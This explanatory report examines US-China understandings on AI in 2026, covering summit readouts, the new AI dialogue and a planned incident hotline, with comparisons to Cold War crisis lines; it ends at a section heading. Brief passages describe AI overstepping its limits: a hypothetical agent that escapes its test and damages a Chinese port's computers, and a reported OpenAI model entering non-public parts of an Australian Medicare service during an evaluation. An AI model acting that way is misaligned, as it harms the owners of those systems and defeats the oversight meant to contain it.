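# Where the United States and China Agree on AI: Transparency, Military Use and Systemic Risk

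## What counts as an agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are rivals and the two leading powers in artificial intelligence. Since 2023 their governments have also talked, with long gaps, about the dangers of AI. In 2026 they announced regular talks on AI risks and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and American officials reported a further understanding on military use. None of these commitments is in a treaty. The public knows of them mostly from the two governments' separate accounts, and in some cases from one official's remarks.

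On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen, alongside an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, reprinted in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". In the same account, Trump called for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, not AI that surpasses all humans.

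Trump told APEC leaders the same day that SI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that called for careful management. He added that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Also on 19 November, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in data centres abroad, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule extends US export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced chips and related technology to China or require a licence for it.

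A government can, without contradiction, want its rival to have less AI and to keep the AI it has under human control. But the day's events make it hard to say how much the two presidents had agreed on.

### Five degrees of agreement

Common ground between two governments can be loose or firm. Five degrees are worth keeping apart, and they run here from the loosest to the firmest:

1. Each country adopts a similar rule at home and promises the other nothing. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and California has passed a law that makes large AI providers mark the images, video and audio their systems produce.
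2. The two governments publish matching statements in separate documents. In September 2026 each announced the same new talks on AI in its own list of summit results.
3. Both governments endorse the same international text. Both put their names to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a British-hosted summit in November 2023.
4. The two governments issue a single statement together. They did so on tariffs in Geneva in May 2025, but not for the AI commitments of September 2026.
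5. Both governments bind themselves by treaty. Both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accept international inspections under it; no treaty on AI binds them both.

The order reflects how hard it would be for either government to deny later what it had accepted, and it is a poor guide to practical effect. A regulator can enforce a domestic labelling rule with penalties, even though the government that made the rule owes the other country nothing and can repeal it at will. A joint statement may commit its signatories to little more than good relations.

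Agreements also differ in how much verification they need, that is, how closely each party must be able to check that the other is keeping its promise. Arms treaties usually need a lot, because a state that disarms while its rival cheats is worse off than before. Less is needed for confidence-building measures, which are modest steps, such as a hotline or an advance notification, that lower the chance of misreading a rival without limiting its weapons. The incident line that the two governments announced in September 2026 is one such measure.

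Some claims of agreement do not reach even the loosest of these degrees, because only one government has made them. On the morning of the Washington summit in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (Associated Press, in Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks at the meeting that day make Trump's statement poor evidence of China's position. Xi proposed that the two sides continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

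Xinhua, China's state news agency, does not confirm two claims about what was agreed in Shenzhen. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Reuters reported the remark in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke only of human control over AI in general and did not mention military operations. Bessent may well be right, since leaders discuss more than their staffs publish, but the claim rests on his word until the Chinese government confirms it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the other claim, that the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI. It also reports Trump saying that the two had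 discussed super intelligence with strong interest, without going into a specific definition of it. Xinhua's account does not mention guardrails.

### How to read a readout

After a summit, each government usually publishes a readout, its own account of the meeting, which the other side has not necessarily approved. A typical Chinese readout gives Xi's remarks at length, then records what "the two sides agreed", then paraphrases the visitor's remarks.

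Whether a statement counts as an agreement depends mostly on its verb. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". On AI, Xi said that China and the United States "should" strengthen communication and keep AI under human control. His statement and Trump's call for cooperation on super intelligence, which is reported in Chinese paraphrase, are compatible proposals, but neither is a joint commitment.

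After the September summit in Washington, each government published a list of results, so the two accounts can be compared. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list in full.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
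|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | No such item |
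| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |

The two texts match almost word for word on AI, so officials very probably agreed on the wording together, and these commitments are firmer than their separate publication suggests. The texts differ on terminology and on Iran. The White House announced a shared decision to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout, and in November Xinhua still used "AI" when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's. If the Chinese side did accept the new name, it has not used it for its own positions. On Iran, the American wording permanently rules out a weapon, while the Chinese wording holds Iran to a promise it has already made.

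Small changes in wording over time can show which side gave way. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May described a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had written "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Respect is a standard term in Chinese diplomacy toward the United States, and China's commerce ministry had used the phrase "mutual respect" that same week, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

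Readouts of the same meeting differ because each government writes for its own public and leaves out what would embarrass it or help its critics. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House did not mention Taiwan, although the island had reportedly featured prominently in the private talks, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*. By contrast, according to Xinhua's Shenzhen account, Trump said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". A topic's absence from a readout is therefore weak evidence that the leaders never raised it, and somewhat better evidence that one side did not want to publicize it.

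Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting exists in two English versions. The one on Guangming Online refers to a "new vision" for the relationship, while *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the Chinese government's website, refers to a "new positioning". The difference comes from translation and is too weak to support an argument.

Reports of speeches can differ in more important ways. IANS, working from White House press pool reports, wrote that Trump opposed "robust" regulation at APEC. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* uses the Turkish word for "globalist" in its version of the sentence. Trump might accept strict rules written by Americans if he opposes only globalist regulation, but not if he opposes robust regulation in general.

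### Who speaks for each government

In the United States, the president sets policy and the National Security Council in the White House coordinates the departments. The Treasury has become the leading department in dealings with China on AI. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the economic negotiations with Beijing and also became the American representative for the planned AI dialogue, partly because David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, left in March 2026.

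The Commerce Department issues export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security, but its authority even over these is limited. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. By then, Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, though he later played them down. The State Department handles diplomacy at the United Nations and with allies, and the Pentagon sets the rules for the armed forces' own use of AI.

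China's foreign ministry states the government's public position and represents the country at the United Nations. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the economic team that negotiates with Bessent. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces many of the domestic rules for AI services. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs.

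Trade negotiators have replaced diplomats at the centre of the AI talks. According to another analysis from Fudan University, diplomatic and scientific concerns shaped the first round, in 2024, whereas the two trade teams now do most of the coordinating. China's commerce ministry confirmed the shift in September, when it announced that the two sides had held their "first" AI dialogue within the economic and trade consultations. The advantage of using the trade teams is that they meet often, but neither has authority over weapons. The American account of an understanding on military AI came from a Treasury secretary, while the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would have to carry it out.

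### What each government wants

American officials say they want to stay ahead in AI and keep international bodies from regulating it. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the United States as the "global leader" in AI. It said its policy was to have American technology adopted worldwide for legitimate commerce and to deny sensitive technology to those who would use it against US security. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

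In May 2026 Bessent said talks with China were possible because "we are in the lead". He also hoped to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them abroad. On this view, the United States can use dialogue to set the terms, but would have no reason to expect good terms if it lost its lead.

Chinese officials ask for a larger role in writing the rules. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China wanted a fair global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations, and offered to continue talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South.

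China also wants access to technology. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, the Chinese government objects to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains, a plain reference to American chip controls. The Fudan analysts call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. In the 2023 document, the government also demands that AI remain under human control and makes developers responsible for this. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen therefore restated an established Chinese position and was not a concession to Trump.

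These aims conflict on chips and the United Nations but overlap on the danger from third parties. Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Xi's September remark about misuse and malicious use expressed much the same concern. Analysts cited in the Fudan study feared that criminals or terrorists could use advanced AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, to disrupt the global financial system. That would be a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm that spreads through whole systems such as finance, infrastructure or society, rather than staying confined to one user or product. Cooperating against outsiders demands little of either government because neither has to restrain itself.

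### The supposed pact of May 2026

Better sources contradict the claim, made on some web pages, that Trump and Xi signed an AI safety pact in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo said on 19 May that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, and mentioned no signed text. On the flight home, Trump said only that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found "few major new deals" of any kind.

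The timing of the later talks shows that the United States and China did not sign an AI pact in May, four months before their negotiators first met. In July officials had still not set dates for the first AI talks of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and the Chinese commerce ministry did not announce that first round until 24 September.

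## Official talks on AI, from Woodside to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments have promised each other AI talks four times since 2023, and public accounts confirm that they met twice. A promise to hold talks is the easiest kind of agreement for rivals to make, because neither government has to reveal anything, accept the other's view, or change what its companies and armed forces do afterwards. The fairest test of such a promise is therefore whether the meeting happens. The talks can still be useful. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warned in May 2026 that a country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter AI Safety China. Officials who already know their counterparts are more likely to ask before they retaliate.

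### One session in Geneva

President Joe Biden and Xi first promised government talks on AI on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, California, at a summit that Chinese officials usually call the San Francisco meeting. The White House wrote in its readout that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese government listed a dialogue on AI among the summit's results, but neither government published a date or an agenda for it.

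Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from the science ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected strongly to US restrictions on their AI industry, including chip controls.

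Each government then issued its own readout. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats tend to call a meeting "candid" when the parties disagreed openly. The two sides produced no joint statement, project or rules, and Geopolitechs compares the session to "setting up the table".

The two governments also wanted different things from the channel. American officials treated it as a specialized way to manage risk and misuse, while Chinese officials saw it as another way to support the overall relationship, much as climate talks had been. A channel with that purpose depends on the general state of relations. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, for example, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

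The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published another explanation of why Geneva led to so little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. This probably explains part of the outcome. But four Chinese technology and industry agencies took part, if only in support, and both of the named American leaders came from security and diplomatic institutions. China had also objected to the chip controls at every level since the United States imposed them in 2022, so a delegation of Chinese engineers would very likely have raised the same complaint.

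In August 2024, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held talks with Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, and the two governments agreed to a second round of talks on AI, according to the title of Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. Biden had less than five months left in office, and his officials never held that round. Biden and Xi still reached an understanding without it, issuing matching statements on human control over the use of nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024.

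Trump's government was "relatively lukewarm" about restarting the talks after he returned to office in January 2025, according to Geopolitechs, although many people had expected him to do so. Its dealings with China on AI were mostly about chips and computing power. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and announced no AI talks. The second round that Sullivan and Wang had agreed on had no set date, so it lapsed without either government having to withdraw, and neither could show when the other had broken the agreement.

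### Beijing, May 2026

Anthropic, an American company, revived the subject on 7 April 2026 when it reported that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. It withheld the model from the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems, and the programme grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials now had a reason to want talks, because they faced a new danger that they could not examine for themselves. American officials could see that other developers, including Chinese ones, would soon build similar models.

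According to Fudan University, the Wall Street Journal had reported by 6 May that the two governments were considering an official dialogue under Treasury Secretary Bessent. American media named unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors as AI topics for the Beijing summit. The Wire China noted that neither government confirmed that list. If the list was accurate, the agenda was broader than anything officials described after the summit.

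Trump met Xi in Beijing in the middle of May. Afterwards Bret Baier of Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries might agree on guardrails. "That could be," Trump answered, but he added that "it is a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,'" when the two countries were competing. In the same answer he said that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and describing the protocol he had in mind against non-state actors. Geopolitechs prints both interviews.

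Beijing was first to formally announce the dialogue. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May, when the White House had still announced no such dialogue, although it had issued its fact sheet on the summit two days earlier. The interviews make it unlikely that China had invented the agreement, but they suggest that Beijing was more willing to be seen making it. A formal dialogue presents China as one of "two leading AI powers", the phrase in Xinhua's report of the announcement, whereas Trump spent much of the Fox interview saying how far ahead the United States was.

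Bessent thought that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant by mid-July. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss. One source said that China needed another month of internal consultation to decide which ministries should send officials, and that it wanted technical talks, not political ones. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, had heard rumours that China might send a senior political figure, Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that leads the Communist Party.

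As late as 7 September, when an Agence France-Presse reporter asked about American statements that the talks were only weeks away, Mao Ning of the foreign ministry would say only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

### Exchange or negotiation

During those months of delay, American analysts argued over what the talks should be for. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing on 14 July, wanted modest talks in which experts from the responsible agencies would meet often and share what they knew about a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. The talks would involve no exchange of concessions and would exclude export controls, Chinese open-source models and Chinese access to American models.

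They take the word "parallel" for this from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. In a parallel process, each government adopts a safety measure because it considers the measure sensible, whatever the other decides. Their example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's, and that the two sides had to negotiate only the timing and setting of the announcement.

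Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, hoped for safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, did not expect arms control, but thought the two governments could build a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both proposals exceed what the next phase of talks could deliver, though they think red lines might follow once the governments have rebuilt some trust.

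Which of them is right depends on whether a country would benefit from adopting the most important safety measures alone. A government that fears for its own banks has every reason to have models tested before release, whether or not its rival does the same, and for measures like this an exchange of methods is enough. Other measures, such as delaying the release of a stronger model, would shrink a country's lead, and no government is likely to take them alone, even after comparing notes with its rival. Trump's remarks in the Fox interview unintentionally supported McGuire's case, because if competition is what stops each side from accepting guardrails, only a mutual commitment can overcome it.

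To rely on a mutual commitment, each government would need some way to see what the other's laboratories were training, and neither is close to allowing that. A modest exchange of views is therefore a more realistic place to begin. But its advocates do not explain how anyone would know when enough trust had returned for a firmer commitment, and without a way to tell, the two governments could go on exchanging views for many years.

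Their advice is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim of keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that almost all Chinese models are open-source, so anyone can download and modify them. They think it would be a mistake to press China on this, because Chinese officials would see it as an attempt to hold back their industry and because the Trump administration encourages open models at home. They would let the experts discuss how to make such models more secure, which they admit is an unsolved technical problem. Until it is solved, the two governments can leave open models alone and still keep advanced capabilities from criminals only if the best open models remain less capable than the best closed ones.

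On one point the two camps agreed. McGuire, who favours tighter export controls, also wanted the AI talks to leave them out.

### New York and Washington

The governments followed neither design. They held the talks in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, negotiated for the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence that adds nothing to the headline. The only specific proposal made public was an American one for an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on creating that system.

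The participants named in the Chinese report were a vice premier, a treasury secretary and a trade negotiator, a disappointing list for anyone who had hoped for a meeting of specialists. AI experts may also have attended, but neither government identified any. Both camps had advised keeping AI separate from commercial disputes, but the same negotiators were bargaining over tariffs that weekend. Still, the meeting took place, whereas the Geneva channel, which diplomats ran separately from other talks, had produced one session in two and a half years.

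When China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the "first" AI dialogue, it may have meant the first under the new arrangement. Restarting the count spared both governments from explaining why the earlier series stopped.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and the lists of results that followed turned the New York conversation into a formal, named dialogue. The two lists' sentences on AI match closely except for their opening verbs. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wrote that the two countries "established" a dialogue. In the Chinese list, which Xinhua published, the two sides "agree on the establishment" of one. Read literally, the American wording means that the dialogue already existed, while the Chinese wording means that it was still to be set up.

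The United States wrote "by" November and China wrote "in" November, which also matters a little, since a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so both counted New York as the previous one.

The shared purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", requires very little, because officials can exchange views without handing over a document or a test result. Bessent had spoken of a protocol in May, but by September the two sides had agreed only to exchange views. The agreed wording specified no chair, level of seniority or frequency, and included only one date that an outsider could check. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit as a whole brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

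Officials on both sides then said the dialogue should have limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported talks but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo appealed for a system centred on the United Nations. Guo also called the bilateral talks "integral to the vision of a constructive China-U.S. relationship", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

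So neither government wants the United States and China to write AI rules for other countries. Kratsios objects to global rules in principle, while Guo wants another body to write them. Guo's answer also showed that the Chinese view of the talks had changed little since Geneva. If the dialogue is part of the broader relationship, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs can interrupt it, and Guo's wording would make that easy to justify.

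### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The new dialogue has two names because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". He had complained about it on social media and used "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations in September. Beijing has kept "AI", although the White House announced that both sides had agreed on the new name.

The name matters because it determines what the talks cover. Under the older sense of "super intelligence", AI that surpasses all humans, the two governments would have agreed to discuss only a narrow class of systems and to warn each other only about incidents involving those systems. Read the same way, the Chinese text would cover every chatbot and automated trading program.

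The difference does no harm for now, since the negotiators must have had the same subject in mind. But neither government has published a definition, so a future administration could narrow the talks by using the word in its usual sense.

### The November session and "minimum guardrails"

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new mechanism would first meet and whether senior officials would take part. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, which she did not name. The foreign ministry had itself led the Chinese side in Geneva two years earlier.

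Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models, discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", and set up the direct line for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) includes these quotations and a warning that "our interests will not always coincide".

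This goes well beyond an exchange of views and resembles the programme that MacCarthy and Schonander had proposed in July. But it is an American official's expectation, stated to an American audience. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's report on the speech, kept the general purpose but left out the testing methods, the human judgment and the direct line. A short news item has to omit some details, but Chinese readers of this one would not have learned that Bessent expected anything specific from their government.

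The reports of the speech also differ on how far the dialogue had got. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases Bessent as saying that the United States had "begun" it. Xinhua reported that the two countries were "currently establishing" it. Bessent spoke of the exchange of testing methods as still to come, so the session due in November had probably not taken place by the tenth.

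Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue. According to BigGo Finance, a website that compiles financial news, the meeting produced the phrase "minimum guardrails", but no definition of it has been published.

The phrase was probably a loose name for things that American officials had already described: the incident line, the comparison of testing methods, and the understanding on human involvement in military operations that Bessent reported the next day. If so, it added no new commitment. It might instead mean limits on what AI developers may do, but that is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech to APEC leaders on the day the phrase was used, which Euronews reported under the title *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The phrase does mark a change in how Trump talked about AI. In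 May he said competition made guardrails "a little hard", and in September he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". By November he was willing to endorse guardrails of some kind, provided that they were small.

November ended with no public account of the promised session, at least in English-language news reports up to the first days of December. Officials may have met quietly. Xinhua gave the New York talks one sentence, and a similar conversation on the edge of another trade meeting could easily have gone unreported. Both governments may also count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since the presidents discussed AI there and Bessent had travelled with Trump. They could then say they had kept their word, but an hour between two presidents, with trade and much else to cover, is a poor substitute for a working session on AI risks. Or the session may have been delayed,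 as the second round was in 2024.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments again publish lists of results there, the details to look for are the date of the "next exchange" and any report from either government on what happened at the last one.

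## Warning each other about AI incidents

The September promise to set up a direct line for AI incidents is harder to keep than a promise to meet, because a government using the line must tell a rival about a failure, often before it understands the failure itself. Bessent explained the American proposal in New York by saying he thought "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important for the two leading AI powers (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

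### One sentence from each government

Each government covered the line in one sentence of its September list of results, and the two sentences match except for the name of the technology. In November Bessent still said the two countries were establishing the line, and neither government has announced that the line is working.

Neither country has publicly defined an incident, and American officials have described what the line would cover in two ways. In New York they proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. Bessent later spoke of warning the other side about a serious incident involving a country's own models, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) paraphrases him. Whether a warning is due depends on how bad the harm is under the New York proposal, and also on whose model caused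 it under Bessent's wording. If an American model shut down a Chinese water company for a day, Bessent's wording would oblige Washington to warn Beijing, but a national security test might not.

EconoTimes also notes that the public statements do not cover who would staff the line or what either side should do after an alert. The governments have not published a deadline for sending or acknowledging a message, a duty to answer one, or any rule on what the receiving side may do with the information. Companies may care most about the lack of a rule on using the information, because a warning that describes a flaw in a model also reveals it to the other country's intelligence services.

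A vague text has some merit. Governments can agree quickly on a confidence-building measure like this one, which, as Lonergan notes, comes without enforcement or verification. The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 was also meant for use "in time of emergency", a term left undefined, but presidents can judge for themselves what counts as one. An AI alert has to begin with engineers at a company, who need to know in advance what to report. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes's summary, that the two countries still lack shared criteria for an alert and a shared idea of how to respond to one.

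### The path of an alert

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes the test and starts damaging a Chinese port's computers.

Before governments can warn each other about an AI incident, the company involved has to notice it and tell someone. A case from June 2026 suggests how slow this can be. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Whether the company noticed late or reported late, governments using a direct line would have had nothing to pass on for three months, even with a close American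 ally involved.

In the port example, the company's report must next reach an official who can authorize a message to Beijing. Domestic reporting laws affect how fast that happens. The Treasury negotiated the line, but it would need cybersecurity and intelligence agencies to verify the report and assess the damage. Lawyers would want to know whether a warning amounted to an admission of liability. Each office has a good reason to wait for better information, but during the delay the port's cranes would remain idle and Chinese investigators would be tracing the intrusion to American computers.

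The message should be short and in writing. AI can now imitate voices well, so a phone call from an unfamiliar official would prove little. In a useful first message, the government sending the warning would say which systems the agent was attacking, that it had not ordered the attack, what the company was doing to stop it, and when the next message would come. It could explain the cause later.

Then the Chinese side has to get the message to the people deciding how to respond, and governments have failed at this before. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible American missile. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase before the military concluded the rocket was harmless.

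Finally, Beijing has to answer, because the American company might need records from the port to find and stop its agent. An acknowledgement alone also matters, because without one Washington cannot tell whether Chinese officials have not read the message, do not believe it, or are preparing to retaliate.

### What earlier arrangements required

According to The Watch, a homeland defence journal, the United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. Later agreements added duties that the hotline agreement did not include.

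| Arrangement | When to use it | What each side must do |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | "In time of emergency" | Keep the link working and deliver messages promptly to the head of government; no duty to send or answer |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | A possible unauthorized or unexplained nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on missile warning systems; interference with those systems; some missile tests | Notify the other side immediately, or in advance for planned tests; try to make the weapon harmless |
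| Nuclear risk reduction centres, agreed 1987 | Missile launches and other events that agreements require each side to report | Run a permanent centre in each capital and meet regularly; extra messages optional |
| US–China defence telephone link, 2008 | Conversations between the two defence ministries, including in a crisis | In practice, no duty to take a call |
| US–China AI incident channel, 2026 | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents", undefined | Nothing published |

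The original hotline was a pair of teleprinters that carried only text, so that neither leader would react to a misheard remark. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Six-Day War. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying toward the ship only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have read the flights as the start of an American intervention.

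The 1971 agreement is the closest model for AI incidents because it deals with accidents. It names the events that require a message, makes the country whose weapon is involved responsible for stopping the danger, and lets either side ask the other for information. The AI line could adopt most of these terms, but private companies own most advanced AI models and anyone can copy some of them, whereas each government owned its nuclear weapons and knew where they were.

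The risk reduction centres made warnings routine. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use them for cyber incidents too, which makes them a precedent for warnings about software. In October 2016 the Obama administration sent a message through the centres to protest against Russian interference in the American election, which was deliberate conduct rather than an accident. But the routine notifications have lasted. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under an older agreement.

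China has treated its lines to Washington differently. When Beijing suspended climate talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, it also stopped meetings on defence policy and maritime safety, according to the South China Morning Post, as well as calls between theatre commanders, the generals and admirals who would lead forces in a regional war. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon said it had immediately requested a secure call between the defence ministers, but that China had refused. China's defence ministry replied that the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The countries' defence ministers had last spoken in November 2022 and did not speak again until 2024.

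China thus made military contact, like the AI talks, depend on the state of the relationship, whereas American officials want a line they can rely on even when relations are at their worst. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a heroic assumption, given past practice" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis. It also argued that such lines can reduce accidental escalation but do little about deliberate escalation.

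China has sometimes answered American calls in a crisis. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack, and General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. The Chinese general took that call and another in January 2021. Chinese leaders seem readier to answer when they are frightened than when they are angry. This is mildly encouraging for an AI hotline, since an unexplained attack on Chinese computers would probably frighten them before it angered them. But if the incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan, they might not answer.

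### The memorandum between the two militaries

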